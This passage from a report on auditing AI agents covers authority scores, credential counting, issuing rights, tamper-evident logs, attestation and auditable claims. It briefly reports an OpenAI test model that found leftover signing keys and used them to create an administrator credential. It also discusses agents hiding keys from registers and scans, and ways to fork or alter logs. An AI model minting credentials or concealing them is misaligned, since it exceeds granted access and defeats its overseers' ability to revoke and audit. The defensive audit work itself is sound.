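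The scores of separate principals should not be added together. A sub-agent that Codex starts in Ask mode has the same authority score as the main assistant, 0.764. Ten such sub-agents would add up to 7.64, but the system could do nothing new. The reviewer, Guardian, may also need to be counted, because in addition to its power to approve, it could achieve 134 of the 599 outcomes by itself, most of them reads.

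Chen and colleagues count every reviewer as a separate principal, however independent or careful. This is a serious weakness if a limit depends on Authority Separation. Parkinson and colleagues cite an Anthropic report that users of its coding agent approved 93 percent of permission prompts. Most of those requests may have been harmless, but a person who approves everything adds as much to the score as one who reads each request. An auditor could report the approval rate beside the score and test the approver with a few requests that should be rejected.

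The researchers may also have missed routes to an outcome. A missed route can only make System Authority too low, so an auditor should read 0.896 as "at least 0.896". A missed route can also make an outcome appear to need more people than it does. Principal Authority can be wrong in either direction.

### Forty outcomes for the retailer's agent

For the retailer's agent, the auditor declares 40 outcomes, such as emailing all customers, changing a price and issuing a refund. She treats the coordinator and its two sub-agents as one principal. Otherwise, the retailer could raise its Authority Separation just by dividing a task between two sub-agents. She does not count the freelancer as a separate principal either, because he carries out the agent's requests without deciding for himself. On both dates, four of the possible outcomes need a manager's approval.

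| | 1 March | 31 March |
|---|---|---|
| Possible outcomes | 10 | 16 |
| Agent alone | 6 | 12 |
| Agent and manager | 4 | 4 |
| System Authority | 10 / 40 = 0.25 | 16 / 40 = 0.40 |
| Authority Separation | (6 × 1 + 4 × 2) / 10 = 1.40 | (12 × 1 + 4 × 2) / 16 = 1.25 |
| Agent's own authority | (6 × 1 + 4 × 1/2) / 40 = 0.20 | (12 × 1 + 4 × 1/2) / 40 = 0.35 |

Nobody removed an approval, but Authority Separation fell because it is an average and the agent can achieve all six new outcomes alone. If all six had required the manager, System Authority would still have risen to 0.40, but Authority Separation would have risen to 1.63 and the agent's own authority would have risen only to 0.28. The auditor should also note which of the six outcomes depend on credentials the agent acquired itself.

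These figures describe what the agent could do, so they don't depend on what it did in March. Zhou and Zhang similarly argue for evaluating the unauthorised effects that remain possible as well as observed behaviour.

An outcome is either possible or impossible, so its definition must include any amounts. In another of Zhou and Zhang's examples, a user allows an agent to buy one item. The agent delegates to two others and permits each to buy one. Both stay within their limits, but together they buy two. If the outcome is defined as "buy more than one item", an auditor would detect this by testing the agents as a unit, but not by testing each one separately.

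### Who chooses the outcomes

Every figure in the retailer's table depends on the list of 40 outcomes. If the retailer wrote the list itself, it could add 40 more that its agent could never achieve, such as changing a hospital's records. System Authority on 31 March would then fall from 0.40 to 16 / 80 = 0.20, and the agent's own authority would fall from 0.35 to 0.18.

The retailer could also divide outcomes more finely, for example by replacing one outcome that needs approval with five narrower ones, one for each product category. There would then be 20 possible outcomes, 8 of which need approval, and Authority Separation would return from 1.25 to 1.40 even though the agent and its permissions had not changed.

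Chen and colleagues chose to weight all 599 outcomes equally to make comparison easier, and they say this does not mean the outcomes are equally harmful. Their method also allows other weights. If one of the six new outcomes were refunding money to any bank account, and the regulator gave it ten times the weight of the others, System Authority would rise from 10 / 49 = 0.20 to 25 / 49 = 0.51.

The regulator, or a standards body on its behalf, should therefore choose the main list and the weights for each industry. Deployers could propose additions, which the auditor would score separately. The list needs a version number, because counts from different dates can be compared only if they use the same version. A regulator could accept a score from a standard portfolio like Agent-599 as evidence about a product, but the score would not describe the retailer's installation, which has its own keys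 and connections. The auditor has to test that installation, preferably on a copy so that she doesn't issue real refunds.

A public list also lets a deployer block exactly what is on it and leave similar outcomes open. To discourage this, the regulator could keep a larger private catalogue and have the auditor draw extra outcomes from it at random for each audit. The auditor would report those results separately, because a different draw could change the score even if the agent stayed the same. She should also publish which outcomes on the main list were possible on each date, with the approvals each required, so that anyone who disagrees with the weights can recalculate the scores.

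## Counting credentials, including those that create others

Suppose two agents can do exactly the same things in a shop's booking system, but one has a single key to it and the other has five. A count of access gives them the same score. But to shut them out, the owner has to cancel one key for the first agent and all five for the second, which keeps its full access as long as any key still works.

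A static API key stays the same until someone replaces it, and a service that receives one can't distinguish the intended agent from a hijacked one (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents*, 2026). An agent can also save a key in its notes, pass it to another agent or use it months after the job is over. Few deployers seem to plan for that. In a survey of nearly 9,000 developers, architects and executives by Postman, a vendor of API software, only 9 percent had a process for retiring an agent (reported in Pogorelec, *AI agent API security hasn't caught up with agents already running*, 2026).

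An agent can also have access without credentials. *Exposed by Design* (2026) found 687 tools on internet-facing servers that appeared to let anyone who connected run operating-system commands without a key or password. An agent that uses one of them gains a lot of access while its credential count stays at zero.

### Four possible units

The simplest rule is to count one credential for each thing that someone would have to revoke. Even with that rule, an auditor could report the number of credentials valid today, the number issued in a period, credential-days, or a score weighted by scope and lifetime. Credential-days add up the days each credential was valid, so two keys that each work for ten days make 20. The table applies the unweighted measures to four invented agents over 30 days.

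| What the agent has | Issued | Valid at the end | Credential-days | Latest expiry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One token, renewed every hour | 720 | 1 | 30 | Within an hour |
| One permanent key, created on day 1 | 1 | 1 | 30 | Never |
| A new permanent key every day | 30 | 30 | 465 | Never |
| 100 keys, created on day 10 and deleted a day later | 100 | 0 | 100 | None left |

A limit of 100 new credentials a month would stop the agent with the hourly token on the fifth day, while the agent with one permanent key would have used only one. To keep the first agent running all month, the deployer would have to make each token last at least 7.2 hours. The limit would therefore discourage the safer practice, since a stolen hourly token stops working within an hour but a stolen permanent key works until somebody cancels it.

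The number valid today avoids this problem, but it is 1 for both agents. Credential-days don't distinguish them either. They are more useful for detecting credentials that existed only between two counts, such as the 100 keys in the last row, which are gone by day 30. Dividing credential-days by the length of the period gives the average number held, which is 3.3 for that agent.

To distinguish the hourly token from the permanent key, the auditor has to ask how long each would keep working if nobody intervened. The example assumes that a separate service renews the token. If the agent renews it with a refresh token that lasts 60 days, the agent has two credentials, one with up to 60 days left. Short lifetimes protect mainly against thieves and forgotten copies. While the renewals continue, the agent's access is as constant as it would be with a permanent key.

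A weighted score is meant to combine all of this in one number. The auditor could take Parkinson and colleagues' weights of 1, 3 and 9 for reading, writing and administering, and multiply each credential's weight by its remaining days, up to 365. A permanent read-only key would score 365, while an administrator token with an hour left would score 9/24, or about 0.4, even though an hour is enough to create a hundred permanent keys with it. The weights also measure scope, which the count of access already covers.

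The best basis for a limit is probably the number of credentials valid today, grouped by remaining life. Deployers could also report credential-days and the number of new credentials issued, with automatic renewals listed separately, because a jump in either figure is a reason to investigate.

### Issuing rights

All the unweighted units count a credential that can issue others the same as any other credential, however many more the agent can create with it. Some services accept any token validly signed with a particular key. Whoever has that key can create a token on a laptop, without contacting the service, that names any user and expires in ten years. Even a log of every later change would have no entry for the new token. Creating credentials through an administrator account usually leaves more evidence, because the service itself creates them, but the account may also be able to create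 more administrators.

Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes a test run in which an internal OpenAI model found signing-key material that earlier agents had left behind. The model used it to create a new administrator credential. An inventory of what OpenAI had given the model would presumably have omitted the leftover key material.

The auditor can conclude that an agent has an issuing right if a credential it creates could do more than the original, name a different user, or outlive the original by more than a short fixed period. The bicycle-shop agent had this right, since the second booking key it created kept working after the owner deleted the first. A refresh token is not an issuing right, because it only renews access that the owner has approved, and the last token it produced expires soon after she revokes it.

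Issuing rights should therefore be listed separately in the accounts and have a much lower limit. American criminal law makes a similar distinction. *Fraud and related activity in connection with access devices*, a section of the U.S. Code, makes it a crime to possess fifteen or more counterfeit or unauthorized access devices, such as stolen card numbers, with intent to defraud, but sets no minimum for equipment that makes such devices. The threshold of fifteen applies to a stock, since *15.12 Access Devices*, a model jury instruction from the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, requires possession of all fifteen "at the same time".

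The law is aimed at fraudsters, whereas many of an agent's credentials are granted by its owner, so the number fifteen has no special relevance to agents. But the reason for treating the equipment differently still applies, since a person with a card-making machine and no cards can make fifteen within a day. A regulator could allow each agent, say, 20 credentials but require specific approval for the right to issue them.

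### Deployment tools that need to issue credentials

Such a rule could cause trouble for agents that deploy software. An agent that starts 50 servers a day may have to give each one its own password or certificate. If the law banned agents outright from issuing credentials, the deployer could have an employee create thousands of permanent keys in advance and give them all to the agent, which would be worse.

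A better solution is to let a separate service issue the credentials. Surapani and colleagues describe "just-in-time" provisioning, in which a system issues authority only when a specific action requires it, after checking the user, the policy and the request. The agent would ask for a credential, and the service would send it directly to the new server. The agent then has no issuing right, as long as it can't change the service's rules and the service refuses improper requests. If the service approves everything, the auditor should treat the agent as having the right, just as she lists the access of a freelancer who does whatever the agent asks.

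Some agents may still need to issue credentials. The deployer can limit them to issuing credentials for new servers, with each credential expiring after one day and at most 50 valid at once. The auditor would record this as a bounded issuing right and add 50 to a worst-case figure for the stock of credentials. Signing keys and full administrator accounts have no such bound, so the default limit for them should be zero. Users of products that offer only a full administrator account would need an exemption, perhaps on condition that a named person reviews every new credential. That review could be a considerable burden for a small firm.

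### Copies, expired tokens, sub-agents and unused secrets

Ten copies of one API key count as one credential, because a single revocation disables them all. The auditor should still record where the copies are, since the key can leak from any of them. She can match copies without seeing the key by comparing hashes, short fingerprints that are the same for identical keys. Two different keys with the same permissions count as two. If two agents in separate units have the same key, it counts once for each of them but only once in the deployer's total.

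Expired tokens often remain in an agent's files, so anyone counting credentials must decide whether to include them. US courts have disagreed about a similar question for stolen card numbers. In *United States v. Onyesoh* (2012), which involved a spreadsheet of 500 expired card numbers, the Ninth Circuit required evidence that the numbers were usable before they could increase the sentence. The Seventh Circuit rejected that reading in *United States v. Popovski* (2017) and does not require prosecutors to prove that each card works. It also counts cancelled numbers, partly because they can help a thief create a false identity.

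An expired token gives no access, so a limit on credentials should not count it, as the Ninth Circuit's approach suggests. But the Seventh Circuit was right that proof for every item is impractical. The auditor could presume that a credential works unless the deployer shows that it has expired or been revoked.

The size of the count can depend heavily on this presumption. *Agent Authenticator* (2026) cites a survey of public GitHub files for MCP (Model Context Protocol), a standard for connecting language models to outside tools. The survey found 24,008 secrets in the configuration files, of which 2,117 were valid, so counting every string would have given about eleven times the confirmed total. Counting only confirmed credentials gives too low a total. According to GitGuardian's *The State of Secrets Sprawl 2026*, a vendor's report, companies that prioritize only secrets they can validate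 miss 46 percent of the critical ones. The auditor should report both the number confirmed and the number that nobody has ruled out.

A coordinator may also give a sub-agent a narrower version of its own token, such as a read-only token that expires after ten minutes. Both agents are in the same unit, so the narrower token adds to the count only if it would keep working after someone revoked the original. Surapani and colleagues list revocation across several such hand-offs as an open problem, so the auditor should test this by revoking an original in a copy of the system and trying the tokens derived from it. A token given to another company's agent also counts for that agent's unit.

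An agent that opens a settings file to look up a web address may also see a database password. It has that credential if it can reopen the file or if its notes or saved conversations contain the password, even if it never uses it. *Popovski* likewise cites an earlier ruling that counted every device a defendant possessed, "whether used or not". If nobody can establish whether the agent kept a copy, the owner can replace the password so that any copy stops working.

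A single post can give the same credential to many agents. *Agents in the Wild* (2026) scanned posts and comments on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, and found 572 strings from 101 agents that matched the format of an API key. Some may be fake or expired, but any working key is now a credential held by every agent that saved it.

### How common long-lived credentials are

Nobody appears to have measured the share of agents' connections that use static keys. The closest figures are for MCP servers, which offer tools to agents through the Model Context Protocol. *A First Measurement Study on Authentication Security in Real-World Remote MCP Servers* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) identified 7,973 live remote servers and found that 29.00 percent used a static token or API key, 30.45 percent used OAuth, and 40.55 percent had no authentication. Static keys therefore accounted for 49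 percent of the servers that required a credential.

*State of MCP Server Security 2025* (Skverer, 2025) gives a much higher figure. The security vendor Astrix studied over 5,200 open-source servers and found that 53 percent relied on static secrets and 8.5 percent used OAuth. Astrix looked at published programs, while Zhou and colleagues looked at servers running on the internet, which may explain much of the gap. *Exposed by Design* reports that 91.8 percent of 414 servers lacked OAuth, including those with no authentication at all. The equivalent figure in Zhou and colleagues' sample is 69.55 percent.

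All three studies count a server once, however many users it has. Zhou and colleagues examined a random sample of the unauthenticated servers and found that most were tests or demonstrations. OAuth doesn't guarantee safety, since all 119 OAuth servers they could test fully had at least one security flaw.

Static keys persist partly because there is often no alternative. Trail of Bits' *Insecure credential storage plagues MCP* (2025) notes that many tools ask for API keys because the service behind them doesn't support OAuth. Static keys also persist because replacing one can break whatever depends on it. ITPro's *Agent identity governance can't keeping up with adoption rates* reports this explanation from the SANS Institute, a security training organisation that surveyed companies about rotation (regularly replacing credentials and cancelling the old ones).

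The SANS survey is the best independent evidence on credential rotation, as its sponsors played no part in its design or analysis. It sampled over 500 security professionals, most of them in the United States (Infosecurity Magazine, *Governance Gaps Emerge as AI Agents Drive 76% Increase in NHIs*). Only 8 percent of organisations replace more than three-quarters of their machine credentials every 90 days, and 59 percent replace fewer than half (Greene, 2026, *SANS 2026 ITDR Report*). Another 15 percent don't know their rate, according to ITPro.

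The survey's headline that 92 percent fail to rotate machine credentials every 90 days is misleading, because that figure includes the 15 percent who don't know and presumably about 18 percent who rotate between half and three-quarters of theirs.

Leaked credentials can remain usable for years. GitGuardian, which sells tools for finding them, retested a set of leaked secrets that had worked in 2022 and found that over 64 percent still worked in January 2026. The figure doesn't describe credentials in general, but it suggests that an auditor shouldn't assume somebody will cancel an old key.

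Figures for the total number of machine credentials are weaker. Help Net Security's *Machine identities outnumber humans 109 to 1* (2026) takes its ratio from the security vendor Palo Alto Networks. ITPro's *How the explosion in machine identities is changing cyber defense* cites another vendor, Obsidian Security, for a ratio above 100 to 1 in many companies and close to 500 to 1 in some sectors. Both ratios are based on identities, such as service accounts, and one identity can have several credentials or none that still work.

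### The retailer's credentials in March

Suppose the retailer's agent gained its four March credentials on the 8th, 15th, 22nd and 29th, and the one from the 22nd included the right to issue others.

| | 1 March | 31 March |
|---|---|---|
| Valid credentials | 5 | 9 |
| Expiring within a day | 2 | 3 |
| Expiring within 90 days | 2 | 3 |
| Expiring later or never | 1 | 3 |
| Issuing rights | 0 | 1 |

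The five original credentials account for 5 × 31 = 155 credential-days and the new ones for 24 + 17 + 10 + 3 = 54. The total is 209, or an average of 6.7 credentials over the month.

If the agent had gained only four ordinary credentials, the retailer could cancel them to bring the count back to five. But from 22 March, the agent could have used its issuing right to create more credentials and store them anywhere, so cancelling all nine might not end its access. The auditor should write "at least 9" until she has checked everything issued with that right since then.

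The service's own list of keys may be enough for this check if the issuing right comes from an administrator account. If it comes from a signing key, there may be no list, and the retailer would have to replace the key, which would also invalidate every legitimate token made with it. The agent would appear to be one credential below a limit of ten, but it would have been in breach of a limit of zero unapproved issuing rights since 22 March.

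## Keeping a credential record that cannot be altered unnoticed

The "at least 9" for the retailer's agent comes largely from records that the retailer keeps, and the retailer would benefit from a lower number. If the register is an ordinary database, an administrator can delete the entry for the credential created on 22 March, and the auditor will see only eight. An agent with an administrator account could do the same. A tamper-evident log is a record that allows any later change or deletion to be detected. It doesn't prevent those changes or reveal credentials that nobody recorded.

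### How a tamper-evident log works

The log is built from hashes, the same short fingerprints that the auditor uses to match copies of a key. SHA-256, a common hash function, turns a file of any size into 32 bytes. Any change to the file gives a different hash, and nobody knows a practical way to make two different files with the same hash.

The simplest design is a hash chain, in which each entry includes the hash of the entry before it. If the retailer edits the entry of 22 March to remove the words "can issue other credentials", that entry's hash changes and no longer matches the one stored in the entry of 29 March. But the retailer could then rewrite that later entry and every one after it, which takes a computer seconds, so the chain only helps if somebody else has a copy of the latest hash. Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner (2026), in *Agent Flight Recorder*, tried edits and deletions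 at ten positions in a log of 10,000 events. A chain alone exposed the changes at nine of the ten positions. It missed those to the last event, because no later entry stored that event's hash.

A chain is also slow to check. To show that an old entry belongs to the chain, the retailer has to supply something for every later entry. A Merkle tree, named after the cryptographer Ralph Merkle, solves this by combining the hashes in pairs. For a log with eight entries, A to H, it works as follows:

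1. The log operator hashes each entry, which gives eight hashes.
2. It joins neighbouring hashes and hashes each pair, which gives four: AB, CD, EF and GH.
3. It does the same again to get ABCD and EFGH, and once more to get a single hash, the root.
4. It signs a short statement with the root, the number of entries and the time. This statement is the signed tree head.

The auditor can now check that entry C is in the log without seeing the other entries. The operator gives her C and an inclusion proof, which consists of the hashes D, AB and EFGH. She hashes C, combines the result with D to get CD, combines that with AB to get ABCD, and combines that with EFGH. If the final result matches the root in the signed tree head, C is in the log exactly as she sees it.

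Each doubling of the log adds one hash to the proof. For a log of a million entries, the proof needs about 20 hashes, because 2^20 is 1,048,576. At 32 bytes per hash, that is 640 bytes. With a hash chain, the equivalent proof for the oldest entry would take about 32 megabytes.

A consistency proof shows that the operator has only added entries since an earlier date. Suppose the log had four entries on 1 March and eight on 31 March. The auditor has the 1 March root, ABCD, and the operator gives her EFGH, the hash covering the four new entries. If hashing the two together produces the 31 March root, the first four entries haven't changed. Other log sizes need a few more hashes, but the proof stays about as short as an inclusion proof.

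Scott Crosby and Dan Wallach worked out efficient versions of both proofs in 2009. Their design needed only 3 KB of proof for a log of 80 million events, according to *Right to History* (Zhang, 2026). Certificate Transparency, a standard published in 2013, brought the idea into use across the web. Websites identify themselves with certificates, and the companies that issue these in effect hold an issuing right for the whole internet. Since the certificates go into public logs, a website's owner can search the logs for certificates she never requested.

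### Two versions of the same log

A dishonest operator can keep two trees. The retailer might show the auditor a log without the 22 March credential and show its own security staff the full log. Each tree is internally consistent, so every proof the auditor requests will be valid. In Bindschaedler and colleagues' tests, neither a hash chain nor a Merkle tree detected any such forks.

The two readers can detect the fork if they compare tree heads. Two heads with the same number of entries but different roots, both signed by the retailer, prove that it kept two versions. But the auditor may not know who else has been reading the log, so it is better for outside witnesses to compare the heads. Each witness stores the last tree head it approved. When the retailer sends a new one, the witness asks it for a consistency proof between the old head and the new one, and signs the new head only if the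 proof is valid. The auditor rejects any head without enough witness signatures.

If two of three witnesses must sign each version of the record, at least one witness would have to sign both of two conflicting versions, and an honest witness would refuse. The witnesses see only hashes, so the retailer doesn't have to show them its credentials. A trade association, an insurer and the regulator could each run a witness cheaply.

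The alternative is to publish the roots somewhere the retailer can't edit. Bindschaedler and colleagues put them on a public blockchain, a ledger that many computers maintain, and detected the fork at all ten positions they tried. They argue that a blockchain is worthwhile mainly when the parties haven't agreed on whom to trust. A regulator can name the witnesses, so it probably doesn't need one.

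### Two recorders for agents and their costs

Bindschaedler and colleagues' Agent Flight Recorder intercepts each tool call an agent makes and logs what the agent proposed, which rules and people approved it, what ran and what changed. Zhang's PunkGo is a kernel, a small trusted program that every action on a user's computer must pass through. The kernel checks whether the agent has permission and records the action in a Merkle tree.

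| | Agent Flight Recorder | PunkGo |
|---|---|---|
| Median time per action | About 0.048 milliseconds | Under 1.3 milliseconds |
| Reported size | 512 bytes stored per event | 448-byte inclusion proof at 10,000 entries |
| Detects a forked log | Yes, through the blockchain | Only if somebody compares roots outside the system |
| Main gap | Actions that bypass the recorder | Anyone with full control of the computer |

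The times are not directly comparable, because PunkGo's includes the permission check and other work as well as the logging. Bindschaedler and colleagues' method adds about 0.027 milliseconds to the 0.020 that their plain log takes, though they report the total, 0.048, as added time. Even the total is tiny compared with the time a request to an online service takes. Storage rose from 272 to 512 bytes per event. The tests used mostly synthetic events on one machine, plus 38 events from real coding agents.

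Publishing the roots costs more. For 100,000 events, with one root for every 100, Bindschaedler and colleagues estimate $2.30 on a cheaper network that runs on top of the Ethereum blockchain and $6,885 on Ethereum itself. They measured the computation but assumed the prices. The interval between roots matters because an intruder who takes over the machine can rewrite any events that no published root covers yet. At one event per second, a root for every 100 events leaves up to 100 seconds of the record exposed.

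A credential register records far fewer events. The retailer's agent gained only four credentials in March, so publishing one root per 100 events might leave the register open to unnoticed alteration for months. Roots should be published at fixed intervals instead. Hourly publication would take 744 roots in March and cost about $1.71 at the lower price.

For an audit, the last row of the table matters more than the cost. Zhang designed PunkGo for people who want to check agents on their own computers, and it doesn't defend against somebody with full control of the machine. The retailer has that control, so PunkGo would protect the auditor from a dishonest agent but not from a dishonest retailer. The Flight Recorder is designed for the possibility that someone takes over the machine, but it can protect only entries made before the takeover.

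### What attestation proves

The auditor may also want to know whether the recorder was running at all. An attestation is a signed statement, by hardware or by a named party, about what software is running or what a credential allows. The IETF's architecture for remote attestation, known as RATS, divides the work among three roles:

- The attester is the machine that has to prove something, such as the server that runs the retailer's agent. It produces evidence about its own software.
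- The verifier compares the evidence with a list of approved software and reports the result.
- The relying party uses the result to make a decision. The booking system, for example, might issue a token only to a server that passed.

The evidence usually comes from trusted hardware, a chip or protected part of a processor with a signing key that the machine's owner can't read. The hardware hashes the software as the machine loads it, then signs the hashes together with a fresh random number from the verifier so nobody can reuse an old answer. The signature is good evidence that particular software was running on genuine hardware at that moment, provided the key hasn't leaked and the chip has no exploitable flaw.

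Checking a program's hash at startup shows which program is running, but it is much weaker evidence about how the agent will behave. *AI Identity* (Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung, 2026) points out that this kind of check does not guarantee what the process will do next. The same approved program may read a malicious email tomorrow and act on it. An agent's notes also change while it runs, so a hash taken at startup won't reveal a password that the agent saved an hour later.

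If a hardware chip creates a key that can never leave it, the auditor knows that no copies exist elsewhere. In their draft, Kasselman and colleagues recommend such storage where it is available, and they also forbid giving the language model access to any credentials. A separate program would then add the credential to each request. The agent still holds the credential, because it can use it, but the model can't copy it into its notes. None of this works for an API key that arrived by email, since the hardware can't show who else received it. To find out what such a key allows, the auditor needs a signed statement from the service that issued it.

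Attestation doesn't show that the agent has no other credentials. Combining it with the recorder would help, and Bindschaedler and colleagues propose such a combination as future work. If the only program through which the agent could act ran on trusted hardware, an outsider could check that it was the published version and that the retailer hadn't switched off its logging.

### What the rules require

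Article 12 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The Act also requires the logs to be kept for at least six months, as Zhang notes. Zhang gives 2 August 2026 as the start date for these duties, but this year's revision of the Act postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the high-risk uses listed in Annex III, such as hiring, and to 2 August 2028 for products covered by Annex I, such as machinery.

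An agent that answers customers and sends newsletters is probably not a high-risk system, so the retailer may never come under Article 12. Even if it did, an ordinary log might be enough, since the Article doesn't prescribe cryptographic protection. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (Zhao et al., 2026) adds that the Article doesn't specify which records would settle a given claim. Technical standards may fill some of this gap. In late September, an international standard on AI logging (ISO/IEC 24970) was at the final-draft stage and a European one (prEN 18229-1) was awaiting approval.

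The United States has only a consultation so far, which imposes no logging duty on anyone. The concept paper by Booth and colleagues was open for comment from 5 February to 2 April 2026 and included questions on auditing and non-repudiation, which means being able to prove who did something even if they deny it. The consultation is planned to lead to a practical guide based on commercially available technology, according to Hogan Lovells' *Shaping the future of AI security*. NIST's cybersecurity centre, the NCCoE, has since released a summary of the comments. According to its project page, *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization*, the centre will release further resources and takes feedback on a rolling basis.

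The most specific text is the IETF's. Kasselman and colleagues' draft, which the working group has replaced with `draft-ietf-wimse-aims`, requires audit records to be tamper-evident. Each must contain at least the following:

- the agent's authenticated identifier;
- the person or system it acts for, if any;
- the resource or tool;
- the action requested and whether the system allowed it;
- the time and an identifier that links related records;
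- any risk assessment that influenced the decision;
- any revocation or other remedy, and its cause.

Zhao and colleagues found that the successor draft's seven minimum fields still leave out the details that determine an action's effect, such as the recipient of an email. For credentials, these details are the scopes, the expiry date and whether the credential can issue others. From a record that reads only "token requested, allowed", an auditor can't tell whether the agent got an hour of read access or a permanent administrator account. A regulator that adopts the draft's list should add those three details, the date the agent could first use the credential, and the person who granted it, if there was one. The draft is unfinished and creates no legal duty by itself.

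### Credentials that never reached the log

A Merkle tree provides good evidence that recorded entries have not been changed (integrity), but almost none that everything that happened was recorded (completeness). If the agent creates a key on 25 March and nobody logs it, every hash and signature will still be correct.

Zhao and colleagues cite an experiment in which researchers introduced 28 omissions and false entries into the log kept by an agent's own software. A hash chain over that log flagged none of them, while a separate log kept outside the software flagged all 28. Seyedkazemi Ardebili (2026), in *NovaFabric*, reports a similar limit for a system that seals whole agent sessions. The system recorded every expected call to a model or to an MCP tool, but its completeness score was only 0.652 across ten scenarios because it doesn't yet capture some kinds of event. He also warns that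 whoever controls the signing key can sign a false record that no later check will detect.

The auditor can use the agent's transcript, the record of its messages, reasoning and commands, to find leads, but she shouldn't treat it as independent confirmation of the credential record. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, has found that the reasoning in such transcripts is often informative but not always a faithful account of why a model acted.

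The best second record usually comes from the service that issued the credential. The auditor checks each list against the other. If a key is on the booking system's list but not in the retailer's log, the log has omitted it. A key that appears only in the log may be an error or a fabricated entry. The retailer's staff shouldn't be able to edit the booking system's list.

Certificate Transparency suggests a stronger remedy. Major browsers now reject new public certificates unless they come with a log's signed promise to include them, so an unlogged certificate is of little use. Services could likewise refuse any agent credential that lacks proof of logging. This would even cover tokens made offline with a stolen signing key, which otherwise leave no trace until somebody uses them. However, every participating service would have to check the proofs, and any that didn't would still accept unlogged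 credentials.

### Testing a claim about nine credentials

Suppose the retailer states that its agent held no more than nine credentials in March. Zhao and colleagues call such a claim auditable when four things are settled before anyone looks at the evidence: the policy and its version, the actions and period covered, the required records and who writes them, and the rule for reaching a verdict. The records must also be obtainable.

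The retailer's sentence fails this test. "Held in March" could mean on 31 March, on average or at any moment, and "this agent" may or may not include the sub-agents. A checkable version would read, "Under version 1 of the counting rules, the coordinator and its two sub-agents never had more than nine valid credentials at the same time between 1 and 31 March." The retailer would also list the records, including its own log and the services' key lists, and name who writes each one.

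Zhao and colleagues' framework has three possible verdicts. A claim is supported if the evidence covers everything in scope and all of it conforms. It is contradicted if authenticated records establish a violation. Otherwise it is undecidable, and the auditor names the missing record. Applied to the retailer's claim, the verdicts might be:

| Evidence | Verdict |
|---|---|
| The booking system's list shows a tenth valid key for one hour on 30 March | Contradicted |
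| The retailer's signed log shows nine and there is no outside record | Undecidable |
| All outside lists together show nine, but the agent had a signing key that can create tokens offline | Undecidable |
| Complete outside records cover every way the agent could get a credential and never show more than nine | Supported |

The first row shows why the claim has to specify "at the same time". A count on 31 March would have found only nine of the ten keys. One well-documented hour is enough to contradict the claim, even if other records are missing. But the auditor must be sure that all ten keys were valid and available to the agent during that hour. If the retailer says it had already cancelled one, she can reject that argument only if the list of cancellations is complete.

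The first of the paper's three conditions for supporting a claim is coverage, meaning evidence that rules out an unrecorded violation. Zhao and colleagues prove that support is impossible without it. In the retailer's case, the March log would be identical whether the agent had only nine credentials or had created a tenth and left it out, so anyone who reads only the log must reach the same verdict either way. That verdict has to be "undecidable", because "supported" would be wrong if the tenth credential existed and "contradicted" would be wrong if it didn't.

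The second condition is that approvals must cover the specific details of an action and come from an independent record. This doesn't affect the total of nine, because a credential counts whether or not anyone approved it, but it does matter for a claim such as "a manager approved every new credential". If the agent's chat window recorded only that the support manager clicked "yes", the auditor doesn't know whether she approved a read-only token or an issuing right. A record from the server that issued the credential, listing its scopes and expiry date, would show which, but not whether she understood what she was approving.

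The third condition is to check completeness separately from integrity. Signatures, hash chains and outside witnesses can't support the retailer's claim if they protect only a list the retailer wrote.

The evidence so far can't settle the retailer's claim, because nobody has checked what the agent created after 22 March with its right to issue credentials. Even a complete list of existing keys wouldn't show which ones the agent had, since it could, for example, have read an employee's password in a settings file. To support the claim, the auditor would also need evidence about everything the agent could read and save during the month. Few deployers are likely to have that evidence unless they keep all credentials in a separate store and screen the files their agents can open.

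Zhao and colleagues' proofs assume that the independent record-keepers are accurate and that the audited party can't alter their records. The paper's worked example uses invented records, and the researchers have not tested how reliably auditors using this method reach the right verdict.

### Estimating what the register misses

When complete records don't exist, the auditor can still estimate how much is missing using capture-recapture, a method biologists use to estimate the number of fish in a lake. They catch some fish, mark them, release them and later catch a second batch. The share of marked fish in the second batch indicates how large the population is.

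Suppose the retailer's register for all its agents lists 40 valid credentials. An independent scan of its servers, files and online services finds 30, and 24 of those are also in the register. The scan therefore found 24 of the 40 registered credentials, or 60 percent. If it also found 60 percent of all credentials, then its 30 finds imply a total of 30 / 0.6 = 50. As a formula:

estimated total = (registered × found by the scan) / on both lists = (40 × 30) / 24 = 50.

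The two lists together contain 40 + 30 − 24 = 46 different credentials, so an estimated 4 are on neither. With numbers this small, chance could move the estimated total by about five in either direction, although the total can't be below the 46 the auditor has seen.

The method assumes that the scan is as likely to find an unregistered credential as a registered one. Deliberate concealment breaks this assumption, because an agent that keeps a key out of the register will probably hide it from the scan too. If the agent has another 20 keys in an encrypted file that the scan can't open, the three inputs are still 40, 30 and 24, so the estimate is still 50, but the true total is 70.

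Partial concealment also has a large effect. The scan found six unregistered credentials. If it finds 60 percent of unregistered credentials, there are 10. If it finds only 10 percent, there are 60, and the total including registered credentials is 100. The auditor could estimate this rate better by hiding harmless test credentials where a concealing agent might hide its own and counting how many the scan finds. The estimate would still be rough because she would have to guess the hiding places.

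Matching errors usually bias the estimate upward. If the auditor misses four of the 24 matches because the lists use different names, the formula gives (40 × 30) / 20 = 60 instead of 50. She should match by hash wherever she can. The estimate is a reason to keep searching, and it can help a regulator compare the quality of registers. It can't disprove a claim that there are only nine credentials, because it doesn't identify a tenth.

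### The privacy cost of full logs

A full log of an agent's actions could also reveal information about the people around it, such as which customers complained, what the support manager asked the agent to do and when she worked. If the log includes credentials, anyone who steals it can use them. Kasselman and colleagues cite existing advice to log a token's hash or identifier instead of the token. Hashes are safe for long random keys, but a thief can guess a short password by hashing millions of likely ones. The register should therefore identify each password by an arbitrary number instead of a hash.

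A log that nobody can alter unnoticed also makes it hard to delete personal data. Bindschaedler and colleagues encrypt the contents of each event and store them outside the tree, putting only a hash and some basic details in the log. An auditor investigating three events out of a thousand receives only the keys to those three. To erase an event, the operator destroys the material from which its key can be derived, and the hashes still match. Bindschaedler and colleagues don't claim that this satisfies EU data-protection law, partly because the remaining details, such as times and tool names, may still identify a person. If a court orders the operator to hand over the key for a whole batch, every event in the batch becomes readable.

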